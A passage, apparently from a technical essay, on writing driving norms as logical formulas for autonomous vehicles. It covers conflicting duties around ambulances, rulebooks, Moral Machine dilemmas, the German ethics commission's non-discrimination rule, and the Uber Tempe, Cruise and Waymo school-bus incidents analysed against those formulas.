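Each has a different trigger, such as ChangeLanes or SlowDown. None has a time limit, so each forbids recording only at the instant of its trigger. A car that starts recording a second after it changes speed, when none of the triggers occurs, satisfies all twelve. In FOL*, the norm is a single formula:

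∀r : RecordPeople ∃m : Measures (m.time = r.time ∧ m.peopleConsentObtained)

Listing the concern "exists RecordPeople and not peopleConsentObtained" would have exposed the gap, because this concern doesn't tie the recording to any other event. Concerns should therefore be as general as possible, even if this produces some spurious reports. It also helps if different people write the rules and the concerns, because anyone who forgot a case when writing the rules is likely to forget it again.

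None of the checks tests whether a rule is right. The single rule `when PersonAhead then SoundHorn` has no conflicts or redundancy and rules out no reasonable purpose, but a car that follows it can sound its horn at a pedestrian and drive on. R8 has a less obvious fault. If there are several lanes and the risk is more than low, it replaces the duty to stop with a duty to change lanes, without requiring the other lane to be free. The rule set has a measure for this, environmentClear, but R8 doesn't use it. A car that swerves around a pedestrian into a cyclist therefore satisfies R8, and none of the published corrections changes that.

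A car can violate a set of rules even if the rules are consistent. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues treat checking the rules for consistency and verifying the agent against them as separate tasks.

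## When duties conflict: ambulances and unavoidable collisions

If a person steps out in front of the ego vehicle *e* while an ambulance waits behind it, a solver can show that *e* will have to break a rule, but not which rule it should break. Somebody has to decide that in advance. Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, a proposal from King's College London, give a car three duties: to respect human life, to give way to ambulances and not to damage other cars. Because these can clash, they put a value on each violation:

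- hitting a person: −2
- not giving way to the ambulance: −1
- damaging a car: −0.5

A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a system has passed a test. Theirs compares the car's last action, a, with the best action open to it after everything it has perceived, α. The car passes if

Obj(ideal after α) − Obj(a after α) ≤ ε

where Obj gives the value of an action and ε is a tolerance.

Akintunde and colleagues describe verdicts on two scenes. In the first, the car blocks the ambulance because making way might damage another car. Blocking carries a penalty of 1 and making way a penalty of 0.5, so the car did 0.5 worse than it could have and fails. In the second, making way would kill or seriously injure a pedestrian, so blocking the ambulance is the best action available. The difference is zero, and the car passes. By the same values, *e* should wait for the person in front of it,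 even though this makes the ambulance wait too.

The tolerance ε has no specified value, but the verdicts limit how large it can be. If ε were 0.5, a car that blocks an ambulance to avoid damaging someone's bumper would pass. If ε were 1, a car that runs over the pedestrian to clear the way would also pass, because −2 is only 1 less than −1. So ε must be smaller than the smallest difference between two duties that the tester cares about.

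The wording of a duty can matter more than its value. Mousavi (2023), in a talk on the same project titled *Testing Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, used a version in which the car has to give way to an ambulance only if this doesn't damage other cars. Under that version, a car that blocks the ambulance to avoid minor damage to another car does nothing wrong.

The three duties also leave out the patient. Blocking an ambulance can kill the person inside, which concerns respect for human life, but the value is −1 for both a cardiac arrest and a broken wrist. Akintunde and colleagues' second template, for judging by consequences, adds up the harm to everyone affected, including the patient. A third template compares the car with a "robotic saint", a model of ideal driving that could be learned from driving logs.

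The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiment, and its simulator was still under development. Nobody has yet shown that three numbers can represent people's judgments about ambulances. In the full design, a program would search for scenes in which duties conflict, and people with a stake in the outcome would review the verdicts. If they rejected one, the system would adjust the values. The process would end when they agreed with the verdicts, whether or not the car passed.

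### Adding, ranking and leaving open

Suppose *e* is in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, and it can let the ambulance pass only by scraping along three of them. Nobody is in danger of being hit. The oracle for duties assigns a value to one action and doesn't add up violations, so counting −0.5 for each car is an extension of the published example:

| | People hit | Ambulance blocked | Cars damaged | Sum |
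|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* stays where it is | 0 | yes | 0 | −1 |
| *e* lets the ambulance pass | 0 | no | 3 | −1.5 |

By the sum, *e* should block the ambulance. With one damaged car, it should let the ambulance pass, and with two the options are equal. Under a strict ranking, with life first, the ambulance second and cars third, *e* should let the ambulance pass however many cars are damaged. This ranking compares the options on the most important duty and considers the next one only if they are equal. Here they are equal on life, and letting the ambulance pass is better on the second duty.

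Adding weights can give very bad results when many cars are involved. Five damaged cars total −2.5 and one person counts as −2, so under this rule *e* should hit a person to save five cars. A drafter can prevent this by making the lower values small enough. If *e* can damage at most ten cars, a value of −0.05 for each keeps their total at −0.5 or better, and the sum then agrees with the strict ranking in every scene with one ambulance. But this only works if the drafter knows the largest possible number of cars.

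The ranking has the opposite fault, since the slightest violation of a higher duty outweighs any violation of a lower one. If the duty to the ambulance is measured in seconds of delay, *e* has to wreck three cars if doing so gets the ambulance through half a second sooner. Counting only delays of more than ten seconds would prevent this, but choosing that threshold means deciding how much delay to accept to avoid wrecking cars.

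A rulebook doesn't have to settle every clash. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rule as a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. Some rules rank above others, but two rules may have no ranking between them, which makes this a partial order. Let v(r, x) be the degree to which outcome x violates rule r. Then x is at least as good as y exactly when

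∀r (v(r, y) < v(r, x) → ∃r′ (Higher(r′, r) ∧ v(r′, x) < v(r′, y)))

In words, if x does worse than y on a rule, x must do better than y on some higher rule. The variables r and r′ range over rules, which are objects in the domain, as in the right-of-way program.

Suppose the duty to protect life ranks above the duties to let an ambulance pass and to avoid damaging other cars, but those two aren't ranked against each other. Letting the ambulance pass is worse for the cars, and staying put is worse for the ambulance. Neither choice is better for protecting life, so neither outcome is at least as good as the other, and the rulebook permits both. It still forbids hitting a person to make way, or scraping three cars when scraping one would be enough.

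| | Letting the ambulance pass damages one car | Letting it pass damages three cars |
|---|---|---|
| Added weights | let it pass | block it |
| Strict ranking | let it pass | let it pass |
| Rulebook with ambulance and cars unranked | either | either |

Censi and colleagues leave this gap deliberately. They would like national regulation, based on public debate, to set the priorities between conflicting rules, and they leave developers to resolve what remains until the planner has a complete order. A developer could rank the ambulance above cars, which gives the strict ranking, or give the two rules equal rank and merge them into one measure with positive weights, which brings back the sum but keeps life ranked above it. Censi and colleagues prove that neither step reverses a preference already in the rulebook.

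Merging the two rules seems better than adding everything up, because no number of cars can then outweigh a pedestrian. The merged rule may still be unfair to the patient. Rule 7 of the German government ethics commission's 2017 report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, requires a vehicle to accept damage to property if this prevents injury to people. If the delay would harm the patient, *e* should therefore scrape as many cars as necessary. In the example from King's College London, *e* learns by radio which vehicles are on a critical mission, so it could use the strict ranking for those and weights for the rest.

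*Ethics of automated vehicles* also proposes that public bodies make such choices, but by defining "ethical goal functions" with input from citizens. These functions would let a car speed or mount the pavement when that makes the road safer. They could differ between regions and change over time.

### A program that reports ties

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes that explicit moral properties should guide an AI system throughout its development instead of being checked only at the end. It demonstrates this with a small program that chooses between actions. Each property has a priority, and an action either violates it or doesn't. The program compares how many properties each action violates at each priority level, starting from the top, and chooses the action with fewer violations at the first level where the counts differ. The priority numbers only rank the properties,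 so a property at level 100 is not twice as important as one at level 50.

In their main example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, at level 100, and lying would violate truthfulness, at level 50, so the program prefers the lie. Neither property refers to the other. The exception to truthfulness comes from comparing the two actions, and the program can still report that the lie was a violation. Nobody has to write and maintain a list of exceptions, as somebody did for double white lines.

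If all the counts are equal, the program reports that the rules don't determine a choice. This is different from the open choice in the rulebook, where the options differ but nobody has ranked them.

Counting violated properties makes such ties common in traffic. Suppose *e* can scrape either one car or three to let the ambulance pass. Both choices violate only the property "don't damage cars", so the program reports a tie, although scraping one car is plainly better. It also reports a tie between hitting one person and hitting five. The program describes an action by a list of yes-or-no answers, without variables for the people and cars, so it has the same weakness as the propositional formulas at the start.

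Drechsler and Plump argue that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of certainty. They suggest asking a human, adding a property or choosing on grounds other than ethics. A car half a second from a collision has no time to ask a human. Reported ties are more useful during design, when engineers can run thousands of scenes and find those where their rules produce a tie. The paper's examples, which are about lying, privacy and manipulation, are meant to explain the program, so they are not evidence of how it would perform on a road.

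### When somebody will be hit anyway

Rulebooks do not include the concept of an impossible demand. Censi and colleagues assume that every outcome may be terrible and that the car still has to pick the least bad one, so their rules measure violations by degree. For example, when a car has to exceed the speed limit, a rule that measures the time spent above the limit favors slowing down again, while a yes-or-no rule does not.

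For collisions, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The refined pedestrian formula treated a late collision at 35 km/h after braking the same as one at 50 km/h without braking. Energy grows with the square of speed, and (35/50)² is 0.49, so under the energy rule the collision after braking is about half as bad. If *e* could instead speed up and clear the crossing before the pedestrian reached its path, the energy would be zero, and speeding up would be the better choice under the rule.

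Censi and colleagues also rank collisions by fault. In one example, a car is travelling too fast to stop for an obstacle in its lane. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses a double solid line to avoid the obstacle. If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car hits the obstacle, because it would be at fault for a crash in the oncoming lane. In a simulated version with oncoming vehicles moving at 1 metre per second, the planned path changed when avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those that others caused.

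If fault strictly outranks harm, the slightest scrape for which *e* is at fault counts as worse than any crash that is somebody else's fault, even a fatal one. Harm to people should therefore rank above fault, so that fault decides only between outcomes that are equally harmful.

### Moral Machine dilemmas as axioms

The Moral Machine was an online survey about what a self-driving car should do when someone is certain to die. According to artint.info's *Social Impact*, millions of people took part. In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes must either go straight and kill a man and a baby crossing on a red signal, or swerve and kill a pregnant woman who is obeying the law.

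TPTP's *The Deathly Dilemma* turns such scenes into an exercise for Vampire, an automatic theorem prover for first-order logic. (TPTP is a library of problems for testing theorem provers.) The victims differ in seven respects: type, age, gender, pregnancy, health, social status and lawfulness. The exercise asks its users to

1. go through the scenes, choose who dies and write down their reasons
2. encode the scene and the rules for counting deaths
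3. encode their moral principles as axioms
4. ask Vampire what the car should do, and "be surprised"
5. change the moral axioms and try again

TPTP's *Background Axioms* supplies the counting. It has two decisions, straight and swerve, and functions that give the number of deaths of each kind for a decision. Users have to add the morality. Somebody who wants the fewest deaths might write

∀d ∀d′ (Deaths(d) < Deaths(d′) → Take(d))

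and somebody who wants to protect people who obey the law might write

∀d ∀d′ (LawfulDeaths(d) < LawfulDeaths(d′) → Take(d))

In the scene with the failed brakes, going straight kills two people who are not law-abiding, and swerving kills one person who is. (The exercise counts a pregnant woman as one person.) The first axiom requires the car to swerve, and the second requires it to go straight.

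Many people would accept both principles, but entering both makes the axioms contradict each other, because another axiom allows only one decision. Vampire can then prove both that the car should swerve and that it should go straight, so the user has to rank the principles or restrict one of them. If each decision kills one law-abiding person, neither moral axiom applies and no answer follows. A real car would still keep moving, usually straight ahead. The background axioms once included a line that forced the car to decide, but that line is now disabled.

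The function for counting "women and children" killed contains a moral mistake because it counts every girl twice. It adds the number of women killed to the number of children killed, and both numbers include girls. A user who told the car to spare women and children first would unknowingly be telling it to value one girl as much as two women.

In the exercise's second model, users rate how much each feature matters, and a formula predicts that the group with the highest score will be saved. TPTP's *The Lessons* lists among its plans a survey to test these predictions, but gives no results. It concludes that moral principles are hard to know, formalise, encode and predict. The exercise is good at revealing that a person's principles conflict, but it doesn't test whether they are right. A user who keeps changing the axioms until Vampire's result matches their first choice may only be making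 the axioms consistent with a prejudice.

The survey found many preferences that should worry a regulator. According to an abstract in the University of Liverpool's *Robotics and Autonomous Systems Series*, most people would generally spare the young over the old, women over men, those of high status over those of low status, and the fit over the overweight. The abstract calls such results "largely irrelevant" to what a car should do.

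### A ban that compares two scenes

The German commission went further than calling these preferences irrelevant and, in its rule 9, prohibited any distinction by personal features when an accident is unavoidable. These features include age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, so the rule excludes at least four of the seven ways the exercise's victims differ. The commission also holds, in rule 8, that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. Rule 9 still limits any such choice the software makes.

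As a formula, the ban on distinctions is

∀s ∀s′ ((Unavoidable(s) ∧ Unavoidable(s′) ∧ Alike(s, s′)) → Action(s) = Action(s′))

Here s and s′ are scenes, and Alike(s, s′) means they are the same except for a person's age, sex or health. Action(s) is what the software would do in scene s, whether or not that scene ever occurs. The car must choose the same action in any two scenes that are alike in this sense.

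All the earlier properties can be checked on one drive at a time, but this one can't. Suppose *e* swerves away from a young woman on the left and hits an old man on the right. Its software may always swerve right, or it may swerve to spare the younger person. The trace is the same in both cases. To distinguish them, one needs to know what *e* would have done if the two people had swapped places, which the trace doesn't show. Computer scientists call a property that compares several traces a hyperproperty.

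A tester can simulate the scene twice, swapping the people in the second run. One pair of runs with different actions refutes the formula, but matching pairs support it only for the scenes tried. If the planner uses random numbers, two runs may differ by chance, so the tester has to compare how often each action occurs over many runs. An engineer might instead prove that the planner never receives a person's age, sex or health, which would make the formula true.

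Drechsler and Plump use non-discrimination as an example of a hard rule, which no other priority can override. Their program represents it as a yes-or-no value attached to a single action. Whether an action discriminates can't be determined from that action alone, so someone must already have compared the scenes to set the value.

A car could also satisfy the formula by accelerating in every unavoidable accident, since it would treat everybody alike. The formula therefore needs to be combined with a rule that makes the car reduce harm, such as the rule about energy.

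Rule 9 has three more parts, which are hard to reconcile. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The axiom about the fewest deaths satisfies the formula, because changing a victim's age doesn't change the count. It is less clear whether the axiom offsets victims, and according to a Bundestag paper, the commission suggested further research and discussion on this point. The third part forbids those who create the risk from sacrificing uninvolved people. If *e* has five passengers and can save them only by swerving onto the pavement and killing a bystander, it must not swerve, even though swerving would mean four fewer deaths. A drafter therefore has to rank this prohibition above any count of victims.

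The principle of double effect may permit a car to swerve where the German rule forbids it. The principle ruled out the smart home's evacuation because a small harm was the means to it. Here, killing the bystander is not a means of saving the passengers, since they would survive even if the pavement were empty. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) formalises several versions of the principle in a first-order logic with additional operators and reproduces scenarios that researchers had used to test whether people follow it.

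### A child in one scene, an adult in the other

In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interviewer asked Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, whether a car that can't avoid a collision should hit a child or an older person. The interview has the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". But there can be good reasons for a car to treat a child differently that have nothing to do with whose life is worth more.

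Suppose a girl of six and a man of seventy are at opposite edges of the road. A car that keeps further away from the girl may simply be trying to hit nobody. A parked car can hide her completely but not him, and she is harder to predict. If the man is walking steadily at 1.4 metres per second, he will probably be about 1.4 metres further on after one second. If the girl might turn and run at 3 metres per second, she could be anywhere within 3 metres of her current position by then. A path that stays 2 metres from each of them may therefore be safe for him but not for her.

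Whether this violates the formula depends on what "alike except for age" means. If only the girl's age changes, she is compared with a very small adult who moves erratically, and the formula allows the car to keep further from typical children than from typical adults. If a typical adult takes her place, size and movement change too, and the same car violates the formula.

The first reading fits the purpose of the ban better, but it has a loophole. Software that steers away from anybody shorter than 1.3 metres satisfies it and still spares children at the expense of adults. To close the loophole, a drafter can let size and movement affect the forecast of where a person will be, but not the weight given to hitting them. Alike(s, s′) would then require the car's forecasts to be the same in both scenes. That makes sense ethically, but a tester would need access to the forecasts and couldn't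 judge the car by its behaviour alone.

The forecast of people's movements can still take age into account. When the perception system recognises a child, the forecast can allow for sudden movements before any occur, and removing that information would probably lead to more children being hit. Under the Highway Code, drivers should slow down particularly for children. This doesn't conflict with rule 9, which applies only once an accident is unavoidable.

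The energy rule fails the test. Because a car is much heavier than a person, anyone it hits ends up moving at roughly the car's speed, with an energy of ½mv². At 35 km/h that is about 950 joules for a 20-kilogram girl and 3,800 for an 80-kilogram man. Taken literally, a rule that minimises the energy transferred to human bodies would have the car hit the child. The rule also violates the formula if body weight counts as part of a person's physical constitution. Measuring impact speed instead avoids this and still makes the car brake.

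Frailty is harder to deal with because the same impact is more likely to kill a man of seventy than a man of thirty. A car that minimised expected deaths would therefore steer towards the younger man, which Rule 9 forbids. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura et al., 2020) describes a theory in which every road user has a claim on how the car behaves, and a pedestrian's claim may be stronger than a passenger's if the pedestrian would suffer the worse injury. The paper presents this as a "what if" study that can accommodate different moral positions. A car can favour a pedestrian over a passenger because the passenger has a metal shell around them, which is not a personal feature. But by the same reasoning it would favour the frailer of two pedestrians, which conflicts with Rule 9.

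### Rare dilemmas and everyday risk

Many people object that such dilemmas hardly ever happen, because a real car seldom has exactly two options, both deadly, with known victims. The commission acknowledged in 2017 that no vehicle yet had all the information needed to reliably assess an accident's consequences, and its rule 5 asks for designs that prevent dilemmas from arising. The moral failure may also come before the dilemma. A researcher quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International gives the example of a driver who speeds through a red light and then has to choose between swerving into traffic and crashing. The research team built seven everyday scenes in virtual reality, such as a parent deciding whether to violate a traffic signal to get a child to school on time.

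Evans and colleagues point out that crashes will continue. About 1.35 million people die on the world's roads each year, and even the most optimistic forecasts they cite predict that autonomous vehicles will prevent only 90% of accidents. If deaths fell by the same share, 135,000 people would still die each year. But that figure doesn't answer the objection, because most of those deaths wouldn't involve a choice between victims.

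The better reply is that ordinary driving distributes risk all the time. The Moral Machine researchers wrote that autonomous vehicles will have to decide how to divide risk among road users. Harris disputes this claim in a talk, objecting to what he calls reckless assumptions about morality and the law. One can share his doubts about letting a survey decide how to divide risk and still accept that driving divides it, because a car's position in its lane puts it closer to some road users than to others.

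Censi and colleagues describe a car that comes up to an obstacle and can either squeeze past within its lane or cross the lane boundary to keep its distance. Their rulebook doesn't rank keeping to the lane against keeping clear of the obstacle, so the developer may choose, which they describe as freedom over details that "we do not care about". They don't present the choice as an ethical one, but if the obstacle is a cyclist, squeezing past puts the risk on the cyclist, while crossing the boundary shifts some of it to the passengers and the oncoming traffic.

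The difference in risk to one cyclist is tiny, but it adds up across a fleet. Suppose that passing 20 centimetres closer raises the chance of hitting the cyclist from one in a hundred million to two in a hundred million. A fleet that passes cyclists a billion times a year would hit ten more every year, even though no car ever faced a dilemma.

Everyday driving is also easier to check for discrimination than unavoidable collisions. A tester can use thousands of recorded passes to compare the average gap that cars leave for men and for women, without waiting for a fatal crash. No two passes are exactly alike, though, and a difference could still come from the roads that each group uses.

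The non-discrimination formula shouldn't simply be extended to these cases, because a car ought to leave more room for a child. A minimum for everybody suits them better:

∀x ∀t ((Cyclist(x) ∧ Passes(e, x, t)) → gap(e, x, t) ≥ M)

Someone still has to choose M, but a single drive can violate this formula, and the formula allows the car to give a child on a bicycle twice the space.

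## Real collisions and near misses judged by written properties

A simulator has a record of which objects are pedestrians, but a real car has to infer this from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light). On a road, every predicate therefore has two versions. Pedestrian(x) applies to a person in the street, while ClassifiedPedestrian(x) applies to an object in the car's software. A car can violate a norm written with Pedestrian(x) while satisfying the same norm written with ClassifiedPedestrian(x).

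### Tempe: a woman pushing a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at about 72 km/h along a street in Tempe, Arizona. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road. The nearest crosswalk was 116 metres away, and signs directed pedestrians to it. The car hit her at 63 km/h and killed her.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her and where it had expected her to go:

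| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's path |
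| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB explains that she was crossing away from a crosswalk and that the design made no allowance for people who do this. A rule in the pedestrian case failed because of a similar restriction, since its variable c ranged only over marked crossings.

Now take a simple norm over the software's own predicates:

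∀x ∀t ((ClassifiedPedestrian(x, t) ∧ PredictedInPath(x, e, t)) → Brakes(e, t))

The drive satisfies this formula. Nothing was classified as a pedestrian, so the condition was false throughout, as it would have been on an empty street.

The refined pedestrian formula gives the opposite verdict if Pedestrian(x) refers to the woman herself and the crossing c is the strip of road she was using. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. With the reaction time and braking assumed in that case, it needed 43 metres to stop, so CanStopBefore was true. She was still on the strip when the car drove onto it, which violates the formula.

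Widening the condition to include bicycles would have made little difference. The software first classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car could still just have stopped, but it didn't predict her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when only about 21 metres were left.

The prediction came so late partly because the software discarded an object's history whenever it changed the classification. Each time, a woman walking steadily across the road became a new object with no past movement. In first-order terms, one person in the real domain became a series of objects in the software's domain. Even a well-written norm can't work on such objects if it refers to the same person at t and t′. Uber later changed the software to keep the history.

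In the last 1.2 seconds before impact, the problem was different. Uber was worried about false alarms, so its software suppressed braking for one second after detecting an emergency. After that second, the car would brake at the maximum the software allowed, 7 metres per second squared, only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The refined formula doesn't require hard braking in that case either, because it places no condition on a car that can no longer stop. Braking at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the emergency was detected would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 30, though the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have made the reduction smaller. Uber later changed this too, so that the car brakes as hard as the software allows even when it can't avoid the collision.

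The formula applies to what the car did and doesn't settle who was to blame, since several people and companies can share responsibility for one violation. The NTSB found that the woman had broken Arizona law by crossing there, and that the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash if she had been watching the road. Uber's system had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

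### San Francisco: stay still or clear the lane

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

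In its recall report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so it had tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

Two norms apply after such a collision. The first is to stay still while a person may be under the car:

∀t ∀t′ ((Stopped(e, t) ∧ t ≤ t′ ∧ ∀u (t ≤ u ≤ t′ → MayBeUnder(e, u))) → Stopped(e, t′))

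MayBeUnder(e, u) means that at time u nobody has ruled out that a person is under *e*. The formula starts from a moment when *e* has stopped, because a car that has just hit somebody can't stop instantly.

The second norm is to leave the traffic lane after a collision, since a stationary car can cause another crash. With a limit of one minute, chosen only for illustration, it is

∀t (Collision(e, t) → ∃s (t ≤ s ≤ t + 60 ∧ OutOfLane(e, s)))

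Cruise's car violated the first formula while trying to satisfy the second, which it would have violated by staying put. If *e* stops in its lane two seconds after the collision and the fire brigade needs ten minutes to free the woman, every possible continuation breaks one of the two norms. LEGOS-SLEEC searches for situational conflicts of this kind.

Few people would have trouble ranking these duties, because moving the car can kill the woman, while a blocked lane mostly causes delay and a risk that warning lights reduce. The ranking can go into the second formula by starting the minute later:

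∀t (RuledOut(e, t) → ∃s (t ≤ s ≤ t + 60 ∧ OutOfLane(e, s)))

RuledOut(e, t) is true at the first moment after a collision when somebody or something has established that nobody is under *e*. The first duty ends and the second begins at that moment, so they no longer clash.

This repair alone would not have saved the woman. Cruise's software already had different responses for different collisions, and it picked the wrong one because it misjudged the collision. The repair depends on how RuledOut gets its value. If RuledOut is true whenever the software fails to detect anyone under the car, a car that has lost track of a person is allowed to move. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that one of the car's side cameras showed the woman's legs until the car came to rest. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track her after the impact.

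The prohibition should be the default, as with the double white lines. If a person was close to *e* just before the collision and no sensor has located her since, RuledOut should stay false until someone has looked. The drawback is that *e* will sometimes block a lane for several minutes after hitting a traffic cone.

### Waymo and the school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a stopped school bus, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. A bus that is loading or unloading children flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. In October 2025, the regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless taxis (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the investigation followed an incident in which a car "failed to stop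 and remain stopped".

The duty has a start and an end, so its formula resembles the refined pedestrian formula:

∀b ∀t ∀t′ ((SchoolBus(b) ∧ CanStopBefore(e, b, t) ∧ t ≤ t′ ∧ ∀u (t ≤ u ≤ t′ → Signals(b, u))) → ¬Passes(e, b, t′))

The duty starts when the bus *b* is signalling and *e* can still stop before reaching it, and ends when the signals stop. To forbid creeping forward as well, a drafter can add that once *e* has stopped for the bus, it stays stopped until the signals stop.

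If the lights and the arm don't stop at the same moment, it is unclear when *e* may go. If Signals(b, u) means that the lights are flashing *or* the arm is out, *e* has to wait until both stop. If it means that the lights are flashing *and* the arm is out, *e* may go as soon as one stops. The first reading is better, because a child may still be in the road and waiting takes a few seconds.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted in December, cars that were stopping or had stopped for a bus set off again before it had switched off its lights or retracted its arm. The start condition had therefore worked, at least in part, since the cars recognised that they had to yield, but the end condition failed. In the first known case, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 8 km/h and then drove on while the arm was still out.

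The reason was a second norm. Waymo's software has a feature that stops its cars from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses. While yielding to a bus, a car could conclude that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and so it moved. In the notation for defeasible rules, the software behaved as if it contained

`mustWait(E) :- signallingBusAhead(E), not impedingPriorityVehicle(E).`

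This exception makes no sense for the bus itself, because a bus that is letting children off isn't trying to go anywhere. If an ambulance is behind the car, the two duties do conflict, and somebody has to rank them. In its remedy, Waymo ranks waiting for the bus above getting out of the way.

The feature had been there for some time without causing this behaviour. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and the software then started to classify the car as impeding somebody when it wasn't. The priority rules were the same in September as in July, but the car behaved differently. Any change to the software that decides a predicate is therefore a reason to retest every norm that uses that predicate.

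Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, which it said happened after the updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car in Austin that met an oncoming school bus with its signals on, on an undivided road. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other cars also passed the bus.

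As in September, the car started correctly and then violated the same formula. This time a person had wrongly judged whether the predicate was true. The drive satisfied a norm over "signals as reported to the car", so a tester who took the assistant's answer as fact would find no breach in the car's own record. But cameras on the outside of the bus recorded the arms.

In the latest official step, NHTSA opened a query on 9 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. NHTSA wants to find out, among other things, what caused those later incidents. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around buses and had received no citations since March. That is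 encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

### Two domains and a bridge between them

In most driving software, a neural network, a program trained on examples, decides whether predicates such as "is a pedestrian" hold. Nobody can tell from the network's millions of numbers what it will classify as a pedestrian. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore write properties about the network's outputs rather than its internals. They treat each output as an event, such as the network identifying a stop sign in a certain part of the image with a probability of 0.9.

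Their central formula has two domains, one of things in the world and one of things the software has detected. With y for the first and z for the second, it is

∀y ((Pedestrian(y) ∧ InRange(y)) → ∃z (ClassifiedPedestrian(z) ∧ distance(z, y) ≤ ε))

The formula requires the software to detect every real pedestrian within range as a pedestrian, with a position error of at most ε metres. In Tempe, the software never detected the woman as a pedestrian, so it violated the formula the whole time she was in range.

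The formula connects norms over detected pedestrians to norms over real ones. Suppose the planner satisfies the norm that *e* always stays at least 2.5 metres from every detected pedestrian, and suppose ε is 0.5 metres. For any real pedestrian y in range, the formula says that some detected pedestrian z is at most 0.5 metres from y. Since the car is at least 2.5 metres from z, it is at least 2 metres from y. The norm over real people therefore follows from the two formulas together, and if it fails, at least one of them must have failed. Checking which one failed shows an engineer whether to look for the fault in the perception system or in the planner.

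The bridge is weak when people stand close together. The formula requires some detection z near each person y, but not a different z for each y, so a father and a small child 40 centimetres apart can share a single detection. The car keeps its distance from both while they stand still, but if the child runs off, none of the software's objects moves with the child.

The formula also requires only that there be a detected pedestrian near every real one. A network that classified every lamp post as a pedestrian could still satisfy it, and a car that braked for all of them would be dangerous too. Uber's one-second delay was a response to this worry. A second formula, which requires a real pedestrian near every detected one, rules out these false detections. In practice, though, it is hard to improve on both formulas at once, because a network that reports pedestrians on weaker evidence misses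 fewer real ones but makes more false detections.

A car cannot check the bridge formula while it drives, because it would need to know about the people it has failed to detect. A tester can check the formula only in a simulation or where somebody has labelled the pedestrians.

### Looking back instead of ahead

Bensalem and colleagues build their language on past-time temporal logic, in which "p since q" means that q holds now or held at some earlier moment, and p has held ever since. They add the quantifiers of first-order logic, so a formula can refer to the same object at different times. Because the formulas depend only on the present and past, a monitor can evaluate them during the drive.

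For the same reason, they use only norms that forbid something. A monitor can detect when a car fails to reach its parking space within ten minutes, but it can never detect a violation of "the car eventually reaches its parking space", because there is always more time.

One of their examples shows how easily a formula can differ from the English sentence it is meant to express. In English, their rule for red lights is that a moving car must not have sensed a red light within the last second. The formula instead forbids a car to be moving if it sensed a red light more than a second ago and hasn't stopped since. If a car senses a red light once, at time 0, and keeps driving, it violates only the English rule half a second later and only the formula three seconds later. The formula is closer to what a driver should do because it leaves a moment to react, though one second is rarely enough to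 stop.

Bensalem and colleagues used the language to write requirements for an automated parking system and for a machine that doses anaesthetics, but they report no measurements of how well any system satisfies them.

They also recognise that a single missed frame (one image in the video) may do no harm, and propose that the software should miss an object in no more than one of X frames. Let Miss(n) mean that frame n violates the bridge formula. Then

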